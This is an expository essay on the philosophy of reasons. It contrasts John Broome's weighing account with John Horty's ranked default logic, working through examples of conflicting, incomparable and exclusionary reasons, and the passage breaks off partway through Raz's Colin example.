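# John Horty's default logic of reasons and John Broome's weighing account

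## Broome's weighing account and Horty's objection to it

In moral philosophy and the theory of knowledge, a reason is a fact that counts for or against an action or a belief. Heavy rain is a reason to stay indoors, and a wet pavement is a reason to believe that it has rained. What a person ought to do, in the sense used here, is what they should do given all the relevant reasons. Reasons often conflict, and philosophers have usually described the step from several reasons to a single ought as weighing. John Broome, a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave a careful general account of weighing in 2004. John Horty, a philosopher and logician at the University of Maryland, objected that Broome's account doesn't explain how the weighing works. He proposed instead a logic of ranked default rules, which let a person draw a conclusion unless something interferes.

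Nair and Horty (2014) introduce the problem in *The Logic of Reasons* with an example. You have promised to meet Emma for lunch. The promise is a reason to go, and if nothing else bears on the matter, you ought to go. On the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. Friendship, and perhaps other duties, give you a reason to rescue him, and you cannot do that and also get to lunch. You clearly ought to rescue Max, but it is less clear how the two reasons produce that result, since either would have settled the matter without the other. The promise is also still a reason to meet Emma, even though you ought to rescue Max instead. Philosophers call this a pro tanto reason, meaning one that counts in favour of an act but that other reasons can outweigh. Nair and Horty observe that standard logic and decision theory do not help here, because neither has a place for reasons in the everyday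 sense. Logic relates premises to conclusions, and decision theory ranks acts by the probability and utility of their outcomes.

### Franklin's columns and Broome's formula

The usual answer is that your reason to rescue Max is weightier than your reason to meet Emma. Horty calls the general view the weighing conception. On this view, reasons contribute weights, and you ought to choose the option with the greatest combined weight.

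Benjamin Franklin described a working version in a letter of 1772 to the chemist Joseph Priestley. He drew a line down a sheet of paper, headed one column Pro and the other Con, and over three or four days wrote down considerations as they came to him. Then he estimated their weights. Where he found one on each side that seemed equal, he struck out both. If one reason for the act seemed equal to two against it, he struck out all three. Whatever survived told him where the balance lay, and if another day or two brought nothing new of importance, he acted on it. Franklin admitted that reasons do not have the precision of algebraic quantities. His procedure is arithmetic all the same, because striking out one reason against two makes sense only if the weights of the two add up. If the reasons for an act have weights w₁, …, wₘ and the reasons against it have weights v₁, …, vₙ, Franklin does the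 act when

w₁ + … + wₘ > v₁ + … + vₙ.

Broome (2004), in *Reasons*, kept the structure of the weighing model but dropped most of its arithmetic. In his general account, each reason for or against an act has a metaphorical weight. The reasons combine to give a result that is some function of their individual weights. If the result favours the act, that explains why you ought to do it.

Broome qualifies the formula in three ways. First, the weights need not be numbers. You can judge that Max's life outweighs lunch with Emma without supposing that it does so by a factor of forty. Second, the function need not be addition. Friendship is a reason to rescue Max, and so is the bare fact that a person is about to die, but their combined weight need not equal the sum of their separate weights. Third, the nature of the reasons may affect how they combine, so a list of weights might not be enough to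 fix the outcome. Broome's *Response* (2015) hints at what he had in mind. The philosopher Kieran Setiya had proposed that if two facts are each a reason for an act, their conjunction is also a reason for it. *Response* rejects this as too simple, because two reasons must sometimes be able to cancel each other out.

*Reason Versus Ought* (Broome 2015) later states the final step more exactly. Each reason has a weight and a direction, for or against the act. If the reasons for the act together outweigh the reasons against it, you ought to do it. Otherwise, it is not the case that you ought to do it. So if the weights are equal, you are not obliged to do the act, but it does not follow that you ought to refrain.

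### Reasons defined through ought

Broome wanted this formula to serve as a definition. Many philosophers treat the idea of a reason as basic. T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, for example, both say that a reason is something that counts in favour of an act, and that "counting in favour" can only mean giving a reason. Broome instead defines two kinds of reason in terms of ought and explanation.

A perfect reason for you to do something is whatever explains why you ought to do it. (Broome renames it a pro toto reason in his 2013 book, *Rationality Through Reasoning*.) If you ought to visit Mr Reed because he is the best dentist around, then his being the best dentist is a perfect reason to visit him. Other reasons cannot outweigh a perfect reason, since by definition you ought to do what it is a reason for.

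That leaves out your promise to Emma, which is a reason to go to lunch even though it is false that you ought to go. Broome's definition of a pro tanto reason includes it. He calls an explanation of an ought, or of the absence of one, a weighing explanation if it has the form set out above. A pro tanto reason for an act is anything that plays the "for" role in a weighing explanation of why you ought to do the act, why you ought not to, or why neither is true. Your promise is a pro tanto reason to go to lunch because it plays the "for lunch" role in the explanation of why you ought not to go.

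In *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it*, Broome compares this with the definition of a force in mechanics. Forces are whatever things have a direction and a strength, combine by vector addition, and explain a body's acceleration, which is their sum divided by its mass. Defining reasons by their role also excludes facts that help to explain an ought without being reasons. Caroline ought to visit the bank because she is in debt, and she is in debt partly because $2,000 is less than $2,500, but that arithmetical fact might well not be a reason for her to visit the bank.

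One worry is that the definition gets the order of explanation wrong, since it seems natural to say that a fact explains what you ought to do because it is a reason. Broome answers that the order of definition can differ from the order of explanation. We define magnetism by its effect, a tendency to draw iron, yet the magnet explains why the iron moves. He also wants a definition that does not take sides between ethical theories that disagree about how oughts arise. Some philosophers think that an absolute rule forbids contradictory beliefs, whatever good such beliefs might do. On their view, the rule alone explains the ought, without any weighing. Others think that you ought to do whatever is best, in which case you weigh goods, and reasons need not come into it. If ought is basic, weighing is one of several ways to explain what you ought to do.

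The definition lets in some odd reasons. Maguire (2016), reviewing *Weighing and Reasoning*, a volume on Broome's work, notes that several contributors independently found the same example. The fact that the reasons for an act outweigh the reasons against it explains well why you ought to do it, so it should count as a perfect reason. But this fact is only the result of the reasons you already had.

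The weighing account is hard to fault as a description of how people compare considerations. Broome's example in the 2013 book is a choice between holidays in Montreux and Marrakesh. Montreux is pleasant and nearer, Marrakesh is more exotic, and suppose that on those grounds you ought to choose Montreux. Most people would readily say that pleasantness and proximity together outweigh exoticness, but would be puzzled if asked for figures. The account is better for being loose here, because a theory that required numbers would imply a precision that nobody's judgement has. Strict addition could also count the same thing twice. Part of what makes Montreux pleasant is its views, so adding "pleasant" and "beautiful views" as separate items would double-count the views. Broome also points to the theory of value, where it is well known that the goodness of a whole depends in complicated ways on the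 goodness of its parts, and he sees no cause to expect reasons to be simpler.

### Are there any weighing explanations?

Stephen Kearns and Daniel Star doubt that anything fits Broome's description. In *Weighing Explanations* (2015), they had already complained that he does not explain what the weight of a reason is. Physical weight is only a metaphor, and if normative weight is a basic notion, it is not clear that Broome has improved on those who take "reason" as basic. Kearns and Star's newer argument uses explanations that have nothing to do with oughts.

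Suppose a man dies of cancer. The cancer was aggressive and his immune system was weak, but doctors caught the disease early and treated him well. This explanation looks much like the one about Montreux. Some facts are for the outcome and some against, and those in favour prevail. Quantities matter on both sides, and each consideration can be described in finer detail without adding a new one. Yet no one supposes that the aggressiveness of the cancer and the weakness of the immune system combine into a single quantity that exceeds another quantity made up of early detection and good treatment. Kearns and Star remark that if there were such a quantity, medical science would presumably be very interested in it.

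Kearns and Star then ask what the losing facts contribute to the explanation if they carry no weight. Early detection and good treatment are part of the causal background, since they could have saved the man, as they save others. They are also evidence that he would live, so they make his death call for explanation. Kearns and Star find the same roles in Broome's other main example, in which you ought to bring wine to a party because you promised to, despite the modest cost. The promise, together with the fact that keeping it is no great burden, explains why you ought to bring the wine. The cost is part of the background. In other circumstances it could have released you from the promise, and it is some evidence that you may come without wine. They argue that once the explanation includes these roles, giving each fact a weight adds nothing to it.

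Kearns and Star argue that value is not the missing quantity, because value belongs to actions and their consequences, whereas Broome's weights are supposed to belong to the facts that explain why one ought to act. Broome also allows that some values may be incommensurable, which would rule out a single scale.

Kearns and Star tentatively conclude that no normative weighing explanations exist and that Broome therefore cannot use them to define reasons. They still accept that reasons have weight. They hold that a fact is a reason for an act if it is evidence that one ought to do it, and they hope to explain the weight of reasons by the weight of evidence.

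The argument rests on an analogy that is presented as suggestive rather than decisive. Maguire presses that point with the case of a student who wins the class prize because she has the highest score in a multiple-choice test, which awards points for right answers and deducts some for egregiously wrong ones. Each answer has a weight, and the combined weights explain the result. Which facts the student knew is not part of the explanation. Maguire calls such explanations quantitative and counts the holiday case among them, with the value of pleasantness, exoticness and inconvenience as the weights. The prize case shows that explanations by combined weight are possible, but it is a weaker model for the holiday, because somebody drew up the test's marking scheme beforehand and no such scheme exists for Montreux. Maguire concedes that Broome has more work to do here.

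Broome has not taken up the argument in detail. He replied in 2008 to an earlier paper by Kearns and Star, but they say he challenged their view of reasons without addressing their criticisms of his. He later partly concedes the doubt in *Reason Versus Ought*, where he writes that weighing explanations need a fuller "arithmetic of weights" and that he does not know whether anyone can eventually give a cogent account of them.

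### Horty's charge of incompleteness

Horty's objection is narrower than Kearns and Star's, and so harder to answer. He raised it in a 2006 draft of *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), a paper that sets out to explain what reasons are and how they support actions and conclusions. He says there that Broome's weighing account is incomplete, not that it is false. Franklin's method has numbers, or something close to numbers, and an operation to perform on them. Broome removes both the numbers and the addition, and does not say what replaces either. This leaves only the claim that reasons have weights of some kind, which combine in some way to yield what one ought to do.

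The lunch story hides how much Broome's formula leaves open, because with one reason on each side there is nothing to combine and comparing the two weights gives the answer. Suppose instead that nobody is drowning, but your sister needs a lift to the station and a colleague needs help with a deadline, and you could do both if you skipped lunch. Each of these reasons is weaker than your promise to Emma. If the promise has weight 3 and the others have weight 2 each, Franklin's rule adds the two weights to get 4, so you should skip lunch. Broome's formula gives no verdict until someone supplies the function. Later writers have proposed rules of combination, but the formula does not favour any of them. Because it lets the nature of the reasons influence the function, any assignment of verdicts to combinations of reasons fits some function that the formula allows.

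The weighing account also doesn't say which questions must be settled first. You have to weigh Max against Emma only because you cannot attend to both, and, as Nair and Horty point out, your belief that you cannot may itself be the product of weighing. For example, you may have weighed conflicting evidence about whether a taxi could still get you to lunch. You need to settle that question before you compare the two acts. Otherwise you might decide that you ought to do both, recall that people can do whatever they ought to do, and infer that there must be a taxi.

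Horty concedes that Broome was only sketching the weighing view, but his complaint extends to the wider literature. According to the abstract of Horty (2012), the book he developed from the paper, little attention has gone to exactly how reasons interact. Horty wants the theory of reasons to meet the standard that Gottlob Frege set for logic in the late nineteenth century. Frege replaced loose talk about what follows from what with an exact notation and explicit rules, so that anyone could check an inference step by step. A theory of reasons should similarly let one work out what one ought to do from a given set of reasons and the relations between them.

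In his *Response*, which answers Setiya and Horty among others, Broome agrees that he gave no adequate account of how reasons combine, and says that providing one is a job for philosophers who think reasons are fundamental. He would rather combine goods, by first working out how good each available act is and then asking how the goodness of acts bears on what one ought to do. He also agrees with Horty that the metaphor of weighing should be used with caution, and adds that in the end it "may even be analytically unsustainable".

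That division of labour is reasonable for someone mainly interested in ought. It fits less well with his definition of a pro tanto reason, because a definition by role can be no clearer than the role. The comparison with force works well because vector addition is an exact rule. Without that rule, "whatever plays that part in explaining acceleration" would specify very little. Broome cites *Reasons as Defaults* as an example of a different way to explain oughts, not as the missing rule, and puts Horty's reasons in a separate category from the pro tanto reasons that figure in weighing.

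## How Horty's ranked default rules turn reasons into oughts

Horty's alternative to weighing comes from artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published default logic in 1980 to formalise reasoning from assumptions that have exceptions, and Horty adds priorities, as several other researchers had done in the 1990s. Horty writes a default as A → B, where A is the premise and B is what you may conclude or decide to do. If you learn that Tweety is a bird, you can conclude that Tweety flies. If you then learn that Tweety is a penguin, you withdraw the conclusion. Standard logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

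Andersen and Rendsvig's *Believing in Default Rules* traces Horty's rules back to Reiter's. Reiter's rules let you infer B from A, provided that a third statement, C, is consistent with what you believe. Horty's rules have the form A → B, which covers the simple case where C is the same as B.

### From defaults to proper scenarios

A default theory has three parts: a set W of facts, a set D of defaults, and a priority ordering < on the defaults, where δ < δ′ means that δ′ outranks δ. The ordering is transitive, no default outranks itself, and some pairs may be unranked. Nair and Horty list several sources of rank. A rule about penguins outranks a rule about birds because it is more specific, a meteorologist's forecast outranks a passer-by's because she is more reliable, and a colonel's order outranks a major's. People also reason about how their reasons should rank, but the basic theory takes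 the ranking as given.

A scenario S is a set of defaults that a reasoner has accepted. Horty defines which scenarios an ideal reasoner could accept. In the formulas below, Prem(δ) and Conc(δ) are the premise and conclusion of a default δ, Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of the defaults in S, ∪ joins two sets, ¬ means "not", and X ⊢ Y means that Y follows from X in ordinary logic.

A default counts as triggered if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions already accepted:

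Triggered(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}.

For Horty, a reason is the premise of a triggered default. Your promise is a reason to meet Emma because you did promise and a default leads from the promise to the lunch. The definition includes S because reasons can form chains. If Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, his word is a reason to conclude that Tweety is a bird. You have a reason to think that Tweety flies only once you accept that conclusion.

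A default counts as conflicted if the facts and the accepted conclusions together rule out its own conclusion:

Conflicted(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}.

A default counts as defeated if a higher-ranked triggered default supports something that, given the facts, rules out its conclusion:

Defeated(S) = {δ in D : for some δ′ in Triggered(S), δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}.

The binding defaults are the ones that the reasoner should act on, given S. They are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated:

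Binding(S) = {δ in D : δ is in Triggered(S), but not in Conflicted(S) or Defeated(S)}.

In ordinary cases, a scenario S is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, so that S = Binding(S). You can find the proper scenarios by picking a set of defaults, working out which defaults would be binding if you accepted that set, and checking whether you get the same set back. An extension consists of the facts, the conclusions of a proper scenario, and everything that follows from them.

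In his 2012 review of Horty's book, Richmond Thomason, a logician at the University of Michigan, calls the first chapter's account of extensions provisional and notes that Horty leaves most of the complications until the final chapters and the appendices.

### Lunch and drowning

Let P be the fact that you promised to meet Emma, C the fact that Max is drowning in the canal, L your meeting Emma for lunch, and R your rescuing Max. The theory is

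W = {P, C, ¬(L ∧ R)}
D = {δ₁, δ₂}, where δ₁ = P → L and δ₂ = C → R
δ₁ < δ₂.

The third fact in W means you cannot both have lunch and rescue Max. The last line ranks the rescue default above the lunch default. The two defaults give four scenarios.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept neither | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |
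| {δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |

Both defaults are triggered whichever ones you accept, since both premises are facts. The lunch default is also always defeated, because the rescue default outranks it and a rescue rules out lunch. If you accept neither default, nothing conflicts with or defeats the rescue default, so you have left out a binding default. If you accept only the lunch default, you rely on a defeated one. If you accept both, your conclusions contradict the facts, and a contradiction entails everything, including the negation of each conclusion. Only {δ₂} matches its own set of binding defaults. Its extension contains R and ¬L, so you ought to rescue Max and miss lunch.

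The promise remains a reason in the proper scenario. Its default is still triggered, though defeated, which is how Horty's logic represents a pro tanto reason that is overridden. The ranking matters only when defaults conflict. If a taxi could still get you to lunch after the rescue, ¬(L ∧ R) is no longer in W, both defaults become binding, and you ought to do both.

The test for defeat has to use W, because lunch and rescue conflict only given the fact, contained in W, that you can't do both. Horty's 2006 draft and his lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, leave W out of the test. The omission does no harm in the penguin case, where the conclusions "flies" and "does not fly" contradict each other without W. In the lunch case, the rescue default would never defeat the lunch default, so the scenario {δ₁} would also be proper and ranking the rescue higher would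 have no effect. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), which uses Horty's logic to restrict what a software agent may do, includes W when it restates his definitions. Knoks and Streit's *Beyond reasons and obligations* also includes W in what it describes as the standard test.

Horty's logic specifies exactly how reasons produce an ought, which Broome's formula does not do. But Horty starts with the ranking already in place, and his logic doesn't explain why a rescue outranks a lunch. Broome likewise assumes that Max's life weighs more.

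### Cases the preliminary definitions get wrong

Horty's slides show that a scenario can match its own binding defaults and still not be proper. Suppose there are no facts and the only default is A → A. Accepting this default gives you A, which triggers the default and makes it binding, so you would believe A on no basis. Horty therefore also requires the accepted defaults to be grounded in the facts. Other default theories have no proper scenario. One default might lead to A from no premise, while a stronger one leads from A to ¬A. Accepting the weaker default triggers the stronger one, which defeats it. But if you drop the weaker default, the stronger one is no longer triggered, so nothing defeats the weaker one and it becomes binding again.

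More ordinary cases also cause trouble. Suppose lunch would cost your last ten pounds, and you have a weak reason to give the money to a charity collector. The promise to Emma outranks that reason, and the rescue outranks the promise. Since you will miss lunch to rescue Max, you will still have the money and should presumably give it away. On the preliminary definitions, however, the promise still defeats the charity default, because it is a triggered, higher-ranked reason to have lunch, which rules out the gift. This holds even though the rescue default defeats the promise, so the only proper scenario contains the rescue default alone.

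Knoks and Streit call the standard test simplistic and replace it with a procedure based on work by Gerhard Brewka. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-ranked remaining reason that is consistent with what the set already contains. Where the ranking has gaps, they run the procedure once for every way of filling them. In the charity case, this correctly gives both the rescue and the gift.

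Brewka's method also helps with the problem of which question to settle first, which Nair and Horty raised against weighing. Suppose you don't know for certain that rescue and lunch exclude each other, but have a reason to think so, such as a bus timetable. The exclusion is then no longer part of W but the conclusion of a third default. The preliminary definitions now give three proper scenarios. In two of them you accept the timetable and choose either lunch or the rescue. In the third you decide to do both and infer that the timetable must be misleading, which is the wishful thinking that Nair and Horty warned about. Changing the ranking doesn't remove this third scenario, because the test for defeat compares two defaults at a time, and the conclusions clash only when all three are combined. Brewka's procedure gives the right answer if the timetable ranks highest and the rescue comes next.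 But this requires ranking evidence about buses against duties to friends, and it is not obvious what such a ranking would mean.

Andersen and Rendsvig make a complaint that applies to every logic in Reiter's tradition. For example, you and your aunt might be the only guests invited to a wedding. If she goes, you have a reason to go because you enjoy her company, and if she doesn't, you have a reason to go because otherwise the couple will have no guests. You have no reason to stay away, so it seems clear that you should go, even though you don't know what she will do. Yet neither default is triggered, since neither premise is among your facts, so no conclusion about whether you should go follows in Horty's logic. Andersen and Rendsvig suggest that anyone who accepts a default A → B should also believe the plain conditional "if A then B", even without knowing A. You could then reason by cases.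 They acknowledge the drawback that if you believe a match will light when struck, you must also believe that a wet match will.

### Two dinners and two accounts of ought

Suppose you have carelessly promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, who would be equally disappointed if you cancelled. Let P₁ and P₂ be the promises and T₁ and T₂ the dinners:

W = {P₁, P₂, ¬(T₁ ∧ T₂)}
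D = {δ₁, δ₂}, where δ₁ = P₁ → T₁ and δ₂ = P₂ → T₂,

with neither default ranked above the other. Both are triggered, and without a ranking neither can defeat the other. Accepting neither is not proper, because both would then be binding. Accepting both contradicts the facts. If you accept δ₁ alone, δ₂ becomes conflicted and δ₁ is binding, so {δ₁} is proper. By the same steps, {δ₂} is proper. One extension contains dinner with the first twin and not the second, and the other contains the reverse.

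Horty offers two ways to get an ought from this. On the conflict account, you ought to do whatever at least one extension supports, so you ought to dine with the first twin and you ought to dine with the second, although you can't do both. On the disjunctive account, you ought to do something if and only if every extension supports it. The extensions support different dinners, but they all support dining with one twin or the other, so you ought to dine with one and are free to choose which. When there is only one extension, as in the drowning case, the two accounts agree.

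Many philosophers think that oughts cannot conflict, and Nair and Horty set out a familiar argument for this. Suppose you ought to meet Sam for a drink and you also ought not to. If you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails, so you ought to meet Sam or throw him into a canal. If two consistent oughts always combine into one, this ought combines with the ought not to meet Sam, so you ought to throw him into a canal.

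Horty's conflict account blocks the last step because the two oughts come from different extensions and no single extension contains both. The account still lets compatible oughts combine. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, the law requires Smith to join the military or do alternative service, and her pacifism requires her not to join the military. These requirements are compatible, so a single extension contains both, and it follows that she ought to do alternative service.

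Thomason reports that Horty finds the arguments against moral conflicts unsuccessful and regards both accounts as viable. Knoks and Streit prefer the disjunctive account because it commits them to less. The choice is easier for beliefs. If two equally reliable friends text you at the same moment to say where they will both be waiting, but name different restaurants, you shouldn't believe that they will be at both. In his slides, Horty calls the policy of believing both conclusions "crazy".

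The twins example does not seem to require the conflict account either. The main attraction of that account is that it explains why you owe something, at least an apology, to the twin you let down. But the promise to her remains a reason on both accounts, since its default is still triggered, and that may be enough to explain why you owe her something. Broome's rule agrees with the disjunctive account about each dinner considered separately. Neither promise outweighs the other, so it is not the case that you ought to dine with the first twin, or that you ought to dine with the second.

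Neither account settles where to go this evening. Thomason points out that intentions have to be specific, so someone making a plan can't adopt only what all the acceptable plans have in common. In his slides, Horty mentions picking any one proper scenario, which he describes as sensible but hard to turn into a rule about what follows from what. Baum and colleagues have their agent pick one at random.

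### Equal reasons and incomparable ones

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student during the Second World War who was torn between joining the Free French and staying at home to care for his mother. Patriotism and a desire to avenge his brother, whom the Germans had killed, favored going, while sympathy and personal devotion favored staying. In Horty's notation, his case has the same form as the twins' case. Two triggered defaults have incompatible conclusions and neither is ranked above the other, so there are again two proper scenarios. On the conflict account the student ought to go and ought to stay, and on the disjunctive account he ought to do one or the other.

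The two cases still differ. The promises to the twins are exactly alike and so equally strong, while the student's reasons seem to come from separate sources of value, country and family, that have no common measure. A small extra reason would settle only the first case. If one twin would be slightly more upset than the other, you ought to dine with her, but the student would be as torn as before if the Free French offered him slightly better rations.

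Horty's ordering can't distinguish equal reasons from incomparable ones, because it contains only the relation "ranks above", and in both cases neither reason ranks above the other. A relation of "ranks at least as high as" would separate them, since it would hold in both directions for the twins and in neither for the student. But the extra information would have no effect under Horty's definitions, because defeat requires a strictly higher rank.

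Nair and Horty argue that unranked pairs of reasons challenge the metaphor of weight, since it is central to the idea of weights that they can be compared and combined. The metaphor handles combination better than Horty's priorities do, because a ranking of single reasons does not determine how strong several are together. The equal reasons in the twins example also fit the metaphor, since equal weights balance a scale, and Franklin routinely struck out equal reasons. Only incomparable reasons are a problem for comparison, because with any two physical weights, either one is heavier or they are equal.

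Such cases may occur with evidence too. Nair and Horty imagine an election in an isolated district where a national poll strongly favours one candidate, while an experienced and neutral local politician confidently predicts a win for the other. The poll is rigorous but may not suit local conditions, and the politician knows the community but may have missed a shift in opinion. Arguably, neither source is stronger than the other, but they aren't equally strong either.

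Broome can allow for both kinds of case because he never required weights to be numbers. If weights need only stand in some order, that order can include ties and leave some pairs uncompared. His rule still works for the student. Neither the reasons for going nor the reasons for staying outweigh the others, so it is not the case that he ought to go, or that he ought to stay. Broome can accommodate incomparable reasons about as well as Horty can. But weights that sometimes can't be compared are less like weights, and in these cases his account looks much like a priority ordering.

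### Where the defaults come from

Horty's logic takes the defaults and their ranking as inputs, and Thomason asks how a reasoner acquires the defaults. A legislature can draft them for a body of regulations, but an individual has to learn them. Baum and colleagues have a "moral judge" correct their agent case by case, telling it what it should have done and for what reason. This leaves open how the judge acquired its own defaults.

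Thomason concentrates on defaults about matters of fact, such as "birds fly". We have a good model of how people learn probabilities, but a default is not a probability, not even a very high one. A single flightless bird does not refute "birds fly", because defaults allow exceptions. Yet some evidence must count against a default, or nobody could learn that they had accepted a bad one. Thomason asks what distinguishes evidence against a default from an exception to it, and he doubts that anyone has a good answer.

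## Reasons that rank or cancel other reasons

So far the ranking of defaults has been an input to Horty's logic. But people also argue about which of their reasons should prevail, and sometimes conclude that a consideration shouldn't count at all. Nair and Horty think the weighing conception fails in such cases. Horty's logic handles them by allowing defaults whose conclusions are about other defaults.

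### Reasoning about the ranking

If someone asks why a meteorologist's forecast should outrank a passer-by's, you will give reasons for trusting the meteorologist, and you may have to defend those reasons too. John Pollock, an epistemologist who developed an earlier logic of reasons, took the strength of each reason as fixed. Nair and Horty want to derive the ranking through the same reasoning that it guides, which they admit may sound circular.

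Horty avoids the circle by treating statements such as δ₁ < δ₂ as ordinary sentences, which can be facts in W or conclusions of defaults. W also contains the rules that the ranking is transitive and that no two defaults outrank each other. Each scenario S then supports a ranking of its own:

δ <ₛ δ′ if and only if W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ δ < δ′.

S is proper if it passes the usual test under the ranking that S itself supports.

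Horty's example is the young Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, who is deciding whether to become a pacifist. An elder of his church advises him to give more weight to his religion, and a party official advises him to give more weight to his party. The defaults are

δ₁ = Quaker → pacifist
δ₂ = Republican → not pacifist
δ₃ = elder's advice → δ₂ < δ₁
δ₄ = official's advice → δ₁ < δ₂.

Nixon has two choices to make, about pacifism and about whose advice to take, so there seem to be four ways to combine them.

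| Scenario | Ranking it supports | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {δ₁, δ₃} | δ₂ < δ₁ | δ₁, δ₃ | yes |
| {δ₂, δ₄} | δ₁ < δ₂ | δ₂, δ₄ | yes |
| {δ₁, δ₄} | δ₁ < δ₂ | δ₄ | no |
| {δ₂, δ₃} | δ₂ < δ₁ | δ₃ | no |

The last two fail because Nixon would act against the advice he had accepted. If he accepts the official's ranking, his reason to be a pacifist is defeated, so he cannot also act on it. Any smaller scenario leaves out a binding default, and any larger one contains a contradiction. Nixon therefore has two proper scenarios, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

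Suppose his father now tells him to trust the elder over the official. This adds the default δ₅ = father's advice → δ₄ < δ₃. Once Nixon accepts δ₅, the elder's default outranks and defeats the official's, which rules out the scenario in which he follows the official. He can't avoid this by ignoring his father, because nothing conflicts with δ₅ or defeats it. The only proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₃, δ₅}, which supports the rankings δ₄ < δ₃ and δ₂ < δ₁. Nixon therefore ought to become a pacifist, even though his father said nothing about pacifism.

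As in the lunch case, the test for defeat has to use W. The elder's ranking contradicts the official's only because W contains the rule that no two defaults outrank each other. Without W in the test, {δ₂, δ₄, δ₅} would also be proper, so the father's advice would not settle the conflict between the two rankings.

Variable priorities can also represent reasons that weaken or strengthen others. In an example from Nair and Horty, Eric and Susan are looking at Tweety from a distance. Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Susan tells you that he isn't. Rachael could then weaken Eric's word as a reason by telling you that his eyesight is poor, or strengthen Susan's by telling you that hers is especially good. A default that ranks Susan's word above Eric's can represent either remark. The remarks differ in effect only when there is a third witness, because Eric's poor eyesight might also rank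 his word below that witness's, while Susan's good eyesight wouldn't affect how those two compare.

### Two drugs

Suppose an object looks red to you. Ordinarily that is a reason to believe it is red, which can be written as the default δ₁ = looks red → red. But suppose you have also taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. The object's looking red, together with the drug, is then a reason to believe it is blue. A second default, δ₂ = looks red and swapping drug → blue, represents this reason and outranks δ₁ because it is more specific. Since the object can't be both colours, δ₂ defeats δ₁. This is rebutting defeat, in which a stronger reason supports a conflicting conclusion.

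Another drug makes everything look red. If you have taken it, the object's appearance is no evidence of its colour. You shouldn't conclude that the object is red, but you also have no reason to conclude that it isn't, since red things look red under this drug too. Pollock called this undercutting defeat. The drug removes a reason from consideration without supporting the opposite conclusion.

In his 2007 paper, Horty represents undercutting with priorities alone. He adds a threshold, t, to the ranking and stipulates that a default below t is not triggered, even if its premise is true. The second drug then gives you the default δ₃ = uniform drug → δ₁ < t, where δ₁ is the default from looking red to being red. Once you accept δ₃, δ₁ falls below the threshold. Because a reason is the premise of a triggered default, the object's looking red is no longer a reason to conclude that it is red. The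 only proper scenario is {δ₃}, and its extension leaves the object's colour open.

Horty at first treated undercutting as an extreme form of weakening, in which a default's priority falls below a threshold. He cites the legal theorist Stephen Perry, who describes an exclusionary reason as one that gives other reasons zero weight, and finds similar views in Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder. He later abandoned this account because the ranking is transitive, so when one default falls below the threshold, every default ranked beneath it does too.

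He uses an example about military orders to show why this is wrong. A Captain orders a soldier to do something, a Major orders her not to, and a Colonel orders her to ignore the Major. The Major outranks the Captain, so if the Colonel's order pushes the Major's below the threshold, the Captain's order falls below it too. That leaves the soldier with no order to follow, but intuitively she should obey the Captain.

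The 2012 book therefore uses what Horty calls exclusionary default theories. These add a predicate, Out, where Out(δ) means that δ is excluded from consideration. The definitions on Horty's slides are

Excluded(S) = {δ in D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Out(δ)}
Triggered(S) = {δ in D : δ is not in Excluded(S), and W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}.

The definitions of conflict and defeat stay the same. The Colonel's order becomes a default whose conclusion is that the Major's default is out. The Captain's default is unaffected, so the soldier ought to obey the Captain. Likewise, the drug that makes everything look red gives you a default with the conclusion Out(δ₁), so the object's looking red is no longer a reason. If you then take an antidote, a further default excludes the drug's default, and the object's looking red becomes a reason again.

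Sometimes, if you disregard a reason, you should also disregard weaker ones. Suppose one mathematician says she has proved a conjecture, a more reliable colleague says he has refuted it, and a third, more reliable still, warns you that the colleague is too unreliable to trust. You should then disregard the first mathematician too, since she is even less reliable. Horty gets this result by adding a rule to W that if a default is out, so is every default ranked below it. Using Out, you can make this assumption only where it fits, whereas the threshold imposes it everywhere.

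### Can a weaker reason exclude a stronger one?

Under these definitions, the rank of the excluding default makes no difference. If Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird and Rachael tells you that Eric is unreliable, her word can exclude his even if she is less reliable than he is. Pollock rejected this, arguing that a belief unjustified by one standard must also be unjustified by any stricter standard. Horty disagrees and mentions legal standards of evidence and the case of a jailhouse informant. He seems to mean that a court with lax standards might hear an informant who discredits a witness, while a stricter court would refuse to hear the informant and could therefore rely on the witness.

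Military orders are different, because a Captain can't order a soldier to ignore a Major. Horty tentatively suggests protecting the Major's default by adding to its conclusion that it is not out. On the definitions above, this does not quite work. A soldier who accepts only the Captain's default excludes the Major's, so the Major's default is never triggered and cannot defeat the Captain's. That leaves two proper scenarios, one for each officer. A safer approach is to add a separate default, with the Major's rank, that leads from the Major's order to the conclusion that the order is not out. The Captain's order does not exclude this added default, so it defeats the Captain's default.

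Some cases of exclusion have no proper scenario. Suppose Eric tells you that he is unreliable. If you accept what he says, you exclude his word as a reason, so you have no basis for accepting it. If you don't accept it, nothing excludes his word, so it is binding again. Nair and Horty note that Pollock's theory accounts for this case and Horty's does not.

### Colin's promise

Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, had described something similar in practical reasoning. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy an excellent education and a chance to make new friends, but the fees are high, and Colin worries that choosing it would undermine support for state schools. He has also promised his wife that he will consider only the boy's interests in decisions about his education. Raz thinks the promise is a second-order reason,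 a reason not to act on certain other reasons, rather than one more reason for or against the school. He calls this kind of reason an exclusionary reason.

Horty models a simplified version with three defaults:

δ₁ = good education → send him
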